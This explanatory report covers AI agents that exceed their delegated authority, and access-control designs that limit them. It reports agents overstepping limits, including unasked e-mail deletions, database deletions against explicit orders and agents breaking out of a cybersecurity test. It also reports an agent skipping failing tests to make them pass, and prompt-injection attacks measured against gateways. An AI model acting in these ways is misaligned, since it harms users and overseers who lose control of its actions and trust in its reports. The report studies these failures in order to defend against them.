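Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged across configurations from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Comparison | Share of runs with an out-of-scope action | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
| Forbidden action does direct harm, or does none | 17.9% or 20.8% | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
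| Malicious injection or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Agent consulted its principal before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | Significant (p < 0.001), but only an association |

Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between completion rate and out-of-scope rate was zero, so agents that finished more tasks were no better at staying in scope. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 15.4% of its runs and GLM 5.3 in 23.7%. A company that chooses a purchasing agent by how many orders it completes therefore learns nothing about whether the agent will stay within its limits.

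Overall, the rate changed little with reasoning effort, but the models differed. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. More reasoning may help an agent notice a limit, but it also gives the agent more chances to find reasons for exceeding it. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

The comparison of harmful and harmless actions used 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in the stakes. The agents may have been slightly more careful when harm was likely, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A safety test that counts only harm, as many do, would have missed more than a third of the out-of-scope runs. The missed actions can still matter to a principal. For example, an agent that deletes old advertisements from an inbox when the user asked only for suggestions has done no damage, but the user now has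 to wonder what else it will do unasked.

In a comparison of 87 pairs of tasks, ordinary pressure led agents to exceed their written limits more often than attacks did, and this was true of all four models. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to recognise hidden commands, whereas a message from a friendly colleague looks like normal work. A company that tests its purchasing agent only with fraudulent invoices will not learn how the agent responds when a warehouse manager writes that the finance director "won't mind".

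Zhang and colleagues also ran each of 30 tasks three times in every configuration. The agent went out of scope at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If every run had carried the same 19% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular combinations of agent and task, so a company can find many of them by running its agent several times on its own typical tasks.

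### Why consulting the principal may not be the cause

Agents consulted their principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and those runs had the lower rate, 14.0%. The pattern held for every model and harness, and remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents decided when to ask, so they may have asked mainly on tasks where the limit is easy to notice and where they might have stayed within it anyway.

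In 313 of the out-of-scope runs, the agent contacted its principal, but in 214 of these it did so only after its first out-of-scope action, too late for a question to prevent it. Counting those 214 as runs without a question would widen the gap to about 5% against 25%. That would also be misleading, because an agent that oversteps on its first move has no opportunity to ask beforehand. A better experiment would require the agent to ask before acting in randomly chosen runs.

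Even if asking helps, the simulated principal probably makes it look more useful than it would be in an office. This principal always answered, had precise requirements, and was instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. A real purchasing manager may be in a meeting, or may approve the request without reading it properly.

The rate in everyday work is probably lower than the overall 19.2%, because all the tasks are based on incidents in which an agent had already gone wrong, and each contains some pressure to overstep. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract. The runs were also short, limited to five minutes and 35 turns, whereas a company might leave an agent working for days.

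### Stated and implied limits

Zhang and colleagues took care that nothing the agent could read revealed the forbidden action. An agent had to infer from "suggest which messages to delete" that it should not delete them. The 19.2% therefore mostly measures how well agents infer a limit, and is weaker evidence about whether they obey an explicit one.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026) measured the difference between capability and authorisation. They built OverEager-Gen, a set of programming tasks in which the user's request is harmless but the agent can easily do more than it was asked. In one task, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like an old backup but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but Claude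 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files.

For 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions that were identical except that one included a block of text setting out the scope of the user's consent. They ran both in Claude Code with three different models:

| Model inside Claude Code | Out-of-scope rate with the scope stated | With the statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
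| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the count from 0 to 13 of the 76 tasks. Qu and colleagues conclude that a test that states the boundary doesn't measure whether an agent can infer one, because the agent only has to check its actions against the text. An agent could score perfectly on such a test and still delete the passwords when a user forgets to mention them. But a test that omits the boundary will make an agent look worse than it would be with well-written permissions. A company should therefore test its agent with the exact instructions it plans to use, including in situations those instructions don't mention.

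These results are fairly encouraging about whether the purchasing agent would keep to the £5,000 limit, which the company has stated explicitly, but less so about whether it would avoid ordering a year's supply of printer paper, which the company did not mention. Even for stated limits, no failures in 76 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. On a larger set of tasks that also varied the style of the request and the clutter in the folder, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. When Qu and colleagues regenerated the 76 tasks from a different random starting point, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time. Stating the scope probably helps, but a company should not expect it to remove 17 percentage points of risk.

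The harness made a large difference in the main set of 500 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks whether to continue. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a program to search for the harmless-looking tasks most likely to make each agent overstep. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and this time OpenHands had the highest average rate of any harness, at 36.2%.

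The SNARE figure is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% only by coincidence. SNARE deliberately concentrates on tasks that cause trouble, and it counts any file unexpectedly added or deleted, including some that a user would have accepted. It also used different settings and some different model versions than the earlier study. Both studies suggest that the harness matters at least as much as the model, but a company shouldn't choose a harness from either ranking.

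### What users report

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a count of all the tasks that people give to agents, so researchers have to rely on complaints and news reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts on Reddit, a discussion site, from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling a task and sorted them into 23 categories. These are the ones closest to the question of limits:

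| What the user complained about | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking | 4.2% |
| It bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| It asked for permission when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

These are shares of complaints, so they do not mean that agents ignore instructions in 13% of tasks. Most of the posts came from communities interested in programming or in running language models, and people are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a dull one. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the users had experienced it. Of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls, five had seen an agent bypass them, though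 this failure made up only 1.3% of the complaints.

The survey also suggests that people may underreport out-of-scope actions, since participants tended to rate the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. A user sees an unnecessary request for permission immediately, but may never learn that an agent read a file it had no reason to open.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what its user thought they had delegated. Many of these involved chatbots or image generators, and the system was working largely on its own in only 91. In one of the 91, which closely resembles the purchasing example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. In a more serious case in July 2025, a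 coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its user had explicitly ordered a freeze on changes.

### A deleted inbox and a deleted database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an AI agent that manages e-mail and calendars, to her main inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut it down. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 e-mails, but AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

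Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives Yue's explanation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness replaces older material with a shorter version, a step called *context compaction*. Yue said her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

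If this explanation is right, the limit was no longer in the text the model was reading, so the model did not disregard it. Training the model to be more obedient would not have helped, but a harness that always kept the instruction in that text might have. The agent had also worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the switch to the full inbox a "rookie mistake". The company with the purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it tried the agent on ten invoices and then gave it a year's backlog.

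Two months later, an agent did more damage by deleting PocketOS's database. Crane, the firm's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it took a single command. The deletion was over in about nine seconds, according to Wang and colleagues, so nobody could have intervened. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated all of its safety rules. This message, which many people read as a confession, is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the action.

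Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, the hosting company, that customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, whereas a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. The agent sent its command directly. Railway later recovered the database and has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. The delay would have made the agent's deletion easy to undo, though it would not have made the agent more likely to obey its instructions.

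Both incidents involved one agent and one user, but in July 2026 many OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions rather than treating it as a barrier. That fits the Replit case, where the order to change nothing was clear. It fits Yue's case less well, since her instruction had probably disappeared before the agent could weigh it. The practical consequence is the same, because the instruction was the only safeguard against deletion in both cases.

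### Dismissal, liability and training

The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit helps to keep employees within their permissions, but it cannot deter an AI agent, which has no job or money to lose. Dismissal also removes an unreliable person, and a company can similarly withdraw an agent. But if it replaces the agent with another copy of the same model, with the same instructions and access, it should expect the same behaviour. An employee remembers a reprimand, but many agents start each session afresh, so somebody has to add the lesson to the agent's instructions. The users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed often did this. After an agent changed more than the task required, one participant began to state the limits of each task and to check every change before accepting it.

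The people responsible for an agent can still be punished, especially where a law such as California's AB 316 stops them from blaming the software. The threat of punishment gives companies a reason to test their agents and restrict their access, but it does not affect what an agent does once it has a £12,000 invoice and a working payment tool.

Training can affect whether an agent stays within its written limits. Before any customer uses a model, its developer can reward it for staying within its limits and penalise it for overstepping. The result is closer to a habit than to a fear of punishment, and a habit might hold even when nobody is watching. Developers can also correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with its staff. However, any fault that remains will be present in every company that uses the model.

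The experiments give some reason to think training can help. In AuthorizationBench, the four models worked on the same tasks in the same harnesses, but their rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. How developers build a model therefore seems to matter, although Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of training. The lower rate under malicious injection would also make sense if training against attacks works. But no configuration got below 10%, so these models' training was not enough to replace other controls.

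Deciding what to reward is difficult. Agents took out-of-scope actions in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed their task, and a developer who rewarded only completion would have given those out-of-scope runs full reward. The developer needs a separate score for scope, which a test like AuthorizationBench can provide. Agents can also learn to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. One Reddit user complained that an agent, asked to make failing software tests pass, had marked them to be skipped. The results from *Overeager Coding Agents* also suggest that a model trained only on tasks that state the boundary may learn to follow stated limits without learning to infer unstated ones. Developers should therefore train on tasks with and without stated limits, and test the model on situations it has not seen.

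Employees might not do much better. None of these studies gave people the same tasks, so nobody knows whether 19.2% is worse than busy office staff would manage. The threat of dismissal did not stop Kerviel, or the officials in New South Wales who split invoices. But an employee who oversteps usually does so at human speed, and colleagues may notice, whereas an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks.

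The company with the purchasing agent should write its limits down as clearly as possible, because doing so takes little effort and probably prevents some breaches. Written limits are enough on their own only where the company could tolerate a breach. A preference for recycled paper can stay in the prompt, but the £5,000 limit should also be set in the payment system, where it applies whether or not the model follows it.

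## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A limit in the payment system prevents overpayments only if the system checks every payment against it. Software that enforces permissions therefore needs a record of who may do what and a checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass. Computer scientists worked out the main principles in the 1970s for computers that many people shared.

### The access matrix and least privilege

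Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971) set out the record as a table called an *access matrix*. It has a row for each actor and a column for each thing the actor might use, and each cell lists the permitted operations. Part of the company's matrix might look like this:

| | Supplier list | Invoices | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Read | Read | Pay, within limits |
| Purchasing manager | Read | Read, approve | None |
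| Finance director | Read, change | Read | None |
| Finance staff | Read | Read | Pay |

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave advice on filling in and applying such a table. They recommended least privilege, checking every access, and refusing access unless the system finds a permission.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to an ordinary program, whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. Suppose the purchasing agent has to find the cheapest toner. It could compare price lists that the company already holds, or log in to each supplier's website with the company's account. If the agent chooses the second plan, the company could grant exactly the logins it needs and still give it more access than the task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore proposes that an agent first look for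 an adequate plan, π, whose required permissions A(π) lie within its current grant, G:

A(π) ⊆ G

The agent would ask for more only if it found no such plan. But plans can be hard to rank. One might read sensitive files on the company's own computers, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside service.

### Four checks on one payment

The checkpoint is often a *gateway*, a program that sits between the agent and the systems it acts on. Suppose the agent asks to pay a £3,000 invoice from an approved supplier whose bank details have changed since the last payment. The amount is within the agent's limit, but the company requires the purchasing manager to approve any change of bank details. The gateway runs four checks:

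| Check | Question | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the request include an invoice number, a payee and a positive amount in pounds? | The amount is missing |
| Existence | Do the company's records contain this supplier and this unpaid invoice? | The agent has made up a supplier number |
| Permission | Is the supplier approved, is the amount within both limits, and has an employee confirmed delivery? | The invoice is for £12,000 |
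| Approval | Has the purchasing manager approved this exact payment? | The manager approved a different account number |

The first two checks catch mistakes, but a request can pass both and still be out of scope. Citigroup's $444 billion order was in the correct form, since 58 million was a valid number of units. The gateway has to run the existence check against the company's own records, because the agent may have copied the details from a fraudulent invoice.

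*Bounded Agents* describes a way to stop an agent from reusing an approval. The approval works once, in one session, and expires. It also contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the details of the action, which changes if any detail changes. If the agent alters the account number after the manager has approved the payment, the payment's hash no longer matches the one in the approval, and the gateway refuses the payment.

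None of this helps if the agent can reach the bank another way, as the agent in the PocketOS case reached Railway with a token it had found. The gateway, not the agent, should therefore hold the bank credential. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, includes a proposal by Alan Karp that would give the agent no secrets. The agent would have to ask a conventional program to use them on its behalf.

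The gateway also has to enforce whatever the bank's credential leaves out, such as the £5,000 limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* expresses the requirement as a comparison of two sets:

actions the controls allow ⊆ actions the policy permits

A gateway that blocks some permitted payments still meets this condition, though it prevents some useful work. So does a gateway that refuses every payment when it cannot reach the supplier list. Refusing seems the right choice here, since a late payment is usually easier to put right than a fraudulent one.

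### Access lists, tokens and the confused deputy

A computer can store the access matrix by column or by row. An *access list* is a column, which records who may use a particular file or account and how. A capability token comes from a row, and the actor holds it as proof of a permission. A system that uses access lists checks who is making the request, while one that uses tokens checks whether the request comes with proof that someone authorised it.

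The difference matters when someone misuses a program's wider access, a problem that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In the version that Bucci and colleagues tell, the deputy is a compiler, a program that translates code and writes the result to a file the user names. A user who is allowed to read a log of billing information, but not to write to it, names the log as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The compiler has permission to write to the log, so the access list contains no error.

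The attack works because the user chooses the file while the compiler supplies the permission. A token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it can prevent this. If the user had to give the compiler such a token for the output file, they could not have chosen the log, because they had no token for it. An office assistant who may spend £800 could similarly send the purchasing agent a token for £800 with a request for a desk. The agent would use that token for the order instead of its own £5,000 limit, so the assistant could not use the agent to buy a £4,000 desk. The problem returns if the agent holds one token that covers many accounts and lets someone else choose the account.

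Access lists make it easy to see who can use an account and to remove someone. They are awkward for agents that exist for only a few seconds, because somebody has to add and delete an entry for each one. They also make sharing slow. If Bob can read Alice's file and wants Carol's help with it, he must ask Alice to add Carol to the list, and if Alice is away he may simply give Carol his password. Tokens avoid the wait, but anyone who steals a simple token can use it, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents can keep a secret from someone who asks cleverly enough. The harness should therefore keep tokens out of the text the model reads.

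### Narrowing a token

If the purchasing agent hands its orders for paper to a sub-agent, it should pass on only the authority to buy paper, in a form the sub-agent cannot widen. *Macaroons*, a type of token that some recent systems give to AI agents, do this with a chain of hashes.

The payment system has a secret key, k. It issues the purchasing agent a token with the text p₀, "approved suppliers, up to £5,000 per invoice", and a code calculated from the key and the text:

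t₀ = H(k, p₀)

H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. To delegate, the agent writes a further restriction, p₁, "Northgate Paper only, up to £500, until 6 p.m.", and calculates a new code:

t₁ = H(t₀, p₁)

The purchasing agent gives the sub-agent both texts and t₁, but keeps t₀. When the sub-agent tries to pay, the payment system recalculates t₁ from its key and applies both restrictions. The sub-agent can add a third restriction in the same way. To remove the second, it would need t₀, which it cannot work out from t₁. The purchasing agent can make the new token without contacting the payment system, so it can delegate even when the connection is down.

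*Bounded Agents* adds a budget that narrows in the same way. It can cap how many times agents pass on a permission, how many irreversible actions they take and how much computing they use. Each sub-agent's budget accounts for what the agents above it have already used, so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent cannot reach more than the agent above it could. The system gave the expected answer in all 99 test chains of two to eight steps.

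Bucci and colleagues think a company that forbids sub-delegation altogether makes its system less secure, because an agent can still share its credential or relay another agent's requests, and the log will then show the wrong actor. This is a good objection to a ban that nobody can enforce, but it doesn't mean every agent should be free to delegate to anyone. The company could consent in advance to narrower grants among its own agents, limit the number of delegation steps, and require a person's consent before an agent passes authority to an outside firm.

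### Two copies, one daily limit

Narrowing each token does not protect a limit that several agents share. Suppose the company runs two copies of its purchasing agent that have together spent £17,000 of the £20,000 daily limit, and each copy has an invoice for £2,500. Paying one invoice would stay within the limit, but paying both would exceed it by £2,000.

| Step | Check first, pay later | Reserve first, pay later |
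|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy A reads the total, £17,000, and finds £3,000 left | Copy A reserves £2,500, which brings the total to £19,500 |
| 2 | Copy B reads the same total and also finds £3,000 left | Copy B tries to reserve £2,500 and the system refuses |
| 3 | Copy A pays £2,500 | Copy A pays £2,500 |
| 4 | Copy B pays £2,500, so the day's total is £22,000 | Copy B waits until tomorrow or sends the invoice to the purchasing manager |

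In the middle column, each copy follows its instructions correctly. The error comes from the gap between reading the total and changing it. The remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. The system accepts a new payment only if

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ £20,000

For copy B, the sum is £17,000 + £2,500 + £2,500 = £22,000, so the system refuses. Counting each payment as soon as an agent sends it, as the EU requires for automated trading orders, narrows the gap but does not close it if two copies can check at the same moment.

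The company could instead split the remaining £3,000 and give each copy £1,500. The copies would then not need a shared counter, but neither could pay its £2,500 invoice, even though the £3,000 was enough for one of them.

When the bank confirms a payment, the system records the reserved money as spent. If the bank rejects the payment, the system releases the money. A *timeout* is harder to handle because the bank has not answered and may or may not have paid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping the money reserved until the bank reports what happened, even though this may delay other invoices.

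A retry after a timeout can also pay the same invoice twice. Ordinary software prevents this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so the bank can recognise the second as a repeat. An AI agent might instead retry by splitting the payment in two or switching to another tool, and the new requests would have new identifiers. The payment system should therefore take the identifier from the invoice and reject any further payment for that invoice while the first is unresolved.

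### Whose authority an action rests on

If two copies of an agent log in as "purchasing", nobody can tell afterwards which one paid. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from Huawei, argue that an agent should have its own identity, not impersonate its user, and act only under a delegation from a user. The system can then check who is acting and what authority that actor has received.

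An identity does not make an agent answerable. Bucci and colleagues compare it to the serial number of a car that has hit yours, which matters much less than who was driving. The company may want the agent's identifier to stop the agent, but it needs to know which person gave the agent its task and permission. Ordinary logs often omit this. If Alice gives Carol access to a file at Bob's request, the log shows only that Alice changed the file's access list. If Carol then misuses the file, Alice may not know whom to ask about her.

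A record of the sub-agent's payment could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay Northgate Paper £450 for invoice 4471 |
| Actor | Paper sub-agent, session 12 |
| Chain of authority | Finance director to purchasing agent to paper sub-agent, with the date and limits of each grant |
| Reason | A team leader's request for printer paper |
| Rules in force | Version 3 of the purchasing permission |
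| Decision | Allowed, with £450 reserved |
| Outcome | The bank confirmed payment at 14:05 |
| Previous record | Hash of the record before this one |

The last entry makes tampering visible, because changing an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the next record. *Bounded Agents* uses such a chain and refuses any action that it cannot record first. The chain alone cannot show that somebody has deleted the newest records, so the company also needs to store the latest hash elsewhere periodically.

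Work on common standards for agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST asked for views on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on *non-repudiation*, which means that nobody can credibly deny an action later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

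The NCCoE is still taking comments to help it draft a description of the project. Its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now calls AI agents "SI agents", for "super intelligence". In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. A company that deploys agents now will have to choose its own format for records like the one above.

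### Withdrawing a grant from a chain of agents

Records of who delegated to whom also help when somebody withdraws a permission. Suppose the purchasing and facilities departments each authorise the same price-comparison agent, which has a sub-agent that reads catalogues. If purchasing then withdraws its permission, simply cutting off the agent and its sub-agent would also stop their work for facilities, which has not withdrawn its own permission.

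Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. They draw the delegations as a network, G, in which each link, e, is one grant. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path connects it to someone entitled to give that authority. Withdrawing a link should remove only the agents that lose their last path:

agents to stop = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a valid path reaches. The price-comparison agent and its sub-agent still have a path through facilities, so both continue, but they should lose any permission that only the purchasing department had granted.

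Suppose facilities withdraws its grant at the same moment. If the system checks each withdrawal separately against the original network, it will find another path both times and stop nobody. It has to remove both links before it checks who still has authority.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 runs of multi-agent workflows built with the LangGraph framework. It preserved a shared agent's access in all 320 cases where the simple method would have cut the agent off despite another valid grant. The rule doesn't suit permissions that require joint approval from two departments, because losing either approval should stop the agent.

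Simple methods can also stop too few agents. If the price-comparison agent has passed work to a supplier's agent, a withdrawal that covers only the agents on the company's own list may miss it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that once agents from several organisations work together, no organisation can control the whole system alone. VERA gives other organisations signed evidence to check a withdrawal, but does not ensure that they learn of it in time. Short expiry times help, because a grant that lasts an hour will end even if notice of the withdrawal never arrives.

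Stopping an agent does not cancel a payment the bank has already received. For that, the company has to ask the bank.

### What enforcement stops and what it costs

*Bounded Agents* tested its checks on the assumption that an attacker had already fooled the model. Its test program waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call itself. The tests used 609 pairs of a task and an attack from AgentDojo:

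| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money to an outsider | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Make an unwanted change, such as a calendar entry | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system stops most thefts by forbidding certain pairs of actions, so its success depends heavily on which pairs are listed. In a second set of tests, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair removed, 39.9% of them succeeded. Of 510 other attacks in that set, which aimed to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because they needed only one action, of a type the agent was allowed to take. *Bounded Agents* does not check the details of a call, so a company would also need rules about amounts and payees.

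The checks also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 pairs, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such requests. On the banking tasks, which are closest to the purchasing agent's work, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. That is a large loss for an agent that handles routine invoices, although a company that knows its own tasks could probably write rules that fit them better.

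In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent, which checks the details of each call, also reduced the attack success rate on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

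Enforcing permissions outside the model may reduce task completion more in other settings. *Bounded Agents* tested an earlier version of Progent with hand-written rules on the AgentDojo banking tasks. Agents completed 59.7% of them, almost the same share as with the paper's own checks.

Both sets of tests measured deliberate attacks, but agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped more often under ordinary pressure. A gateway should block unauthorised actions equally well in both cases, because it checks the requested action and not the agent's reason for requesting it.

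### A permitted payment for the wrong purpose

Ignoring reasons is also the method's main weakness. Suppose a team leader needs a projector for a client meeting on Thursday. The agent orders one for £900 from an approved supplier, and it arrives on Friday. The supplier, the amount and the daily total are all within the permission, so every check passes, but the purchase is useless for the meeting. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that its checks restrict what an agent can do and in what combinations, but do not establish whether a permitted action is the right one.

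A system can check part of the purpose if somebody writes it down in advance. *Bounded Agents* lets the user state an objective for the session and list the kinds of action and the resources it requires. But the software compares categories of action, so an unwanted action can pass if the task allows others of the same kind. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded in its AgentDojo tests, 12 created an unwanted calendar entry during a task that legitimately involved the same kind of action.

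Delegation makes the problem worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that small misunderstandings can spread along a chain when each agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule. A manager might ask for lower printing costs. The first agent asks a second for cheaper paper, the second asks a third for bulk discounts, and the third orders enough paper for two years. The company then spends more on printing this year than it would have otherwise, even if each agent had less authority than the one before. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, even when no rule forbids the request.

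The company can add some knowledge of the purpose to the checks by asking the people who have it. If the team leader has to enter the date of the meeting, the gateway can reject a projector that would arrive too late. It can't enforce a requirement that nobody thought to enter, such as compatibility with the client's laptop.

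## When an AI agent should ask, and whom

An agent that cannot tell whether a projector will work with the client's laptop can ask the team leader before ordering it. Escalating interrupts the work because the agent has to wait for an answer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the answer can come from a person, a more authorised agent or another system.

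Whoever sets up the agent has to choose what makes it ask (the *trigger*), who answers (the *approver*), what the approver sees, and what happens if nobody answers. For the purchasing agent, the choices might look like this:

| Trigger | Approver | What the approver sees | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order comes to £12,000 | Purchasing manager, with the head of the team that is paying | The employee's request and three quotes | The agent does not place the order |
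| A supplier's bank details have changed | Purchasing manager | The old and new details, and a phone number from the company's own files | The agent does not pay |
| An invoice lists ten chairs but the order was for eight | The employee who asked for them | The order and the invoice side by side | The agent holds the invoice and works on others |
| Two brands of paper seem equally good | The employee who asked for paper | Both prices and delivery dates | The agent orders the cheaper one, if it can still cancel |

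### Lack of permission and doubt

The agent must ask about the £12,000 order and the new bank details because it has no permission to go ahead alone. It asks about the chairs and the paper because it is unsure what to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines both kinds of trigger in one rule. An agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost is above its spending limit. An agent that expects to succeed must therefore still escalate when the cost is above its limit.

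The agent may well be right that the £12,000 order is necessary and fairly priced, but it still has to ask, even if it is 99% sure. The purchasing manager may know that the warehouse is about to close, or may want to spend the money on something else. The company has also decided who should answer for a purchase of that size. If confidence could replace permission, each agent would in effect set its own spending limit, and more overconfident agents would have higher limits.

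Models are also unreliable judges of when to ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions with recorded real outcomes, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated how accurate a prediction had to be before each model would act on it more often than not. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. Two other models would have escalated most decisions even with perfect accuracy. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation.

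Some of this can be corrected. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 64.7% of the time. That rose to 87.1% when it reasoned for longer and the prompt specified that a mistake would cost four times as much as a question. A model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to calculate the expected costs was almost always right, but only when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. A purchasing agent rarely has that information. Newer models may judge better, but agents that overstepped in AuthorizationBench also often consulted their principal only afterwards. A company should therefore set a fixed rule in the payment system that makes the agent ask about anything important, and treat questions the agent asks because it is unsure as a bonus.

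### What a question is worth

Every question takes up somebody's time. A simple test is to ask when

p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the act is unauthorised, h is the chance that the reviewer catches an unauthorised act, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose that 2% of a certain kind of payment are unauthorised, that each of those would lose the company £500, and that a question costs £2, or about four minutes of a manager's time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of unauthorised payments saves an average of £1.36 per question (0.02 × 0.136 × £500), which is less than the question costs. One who catches 89% saves £8.90. At the same 2% rate and £2 cost, asking the weaker reviewer is worthwhile only if the possible loss is above about £735, compared with about £112 for the stronger reviewer.

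The £500, the 2% and the £2 are invented. The two catch rates come from an experiment with programmers' tools, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and software caught 89%. Nobody knows whether the rates would be similar for invoices. An automated check would also usually cost much less than £2. The example still shows that a question can be a waste of time, even when the risk is real, if the person who answers seldom notices anything wrong.

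The test leaves out the harm a reviewer does by refusing something legitimate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, includes it in a rule for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. If b is the chance that the agent is right and q is the chance that the stronger model is right, the agent should hand over a finished answer when

b < q − c ÷ L

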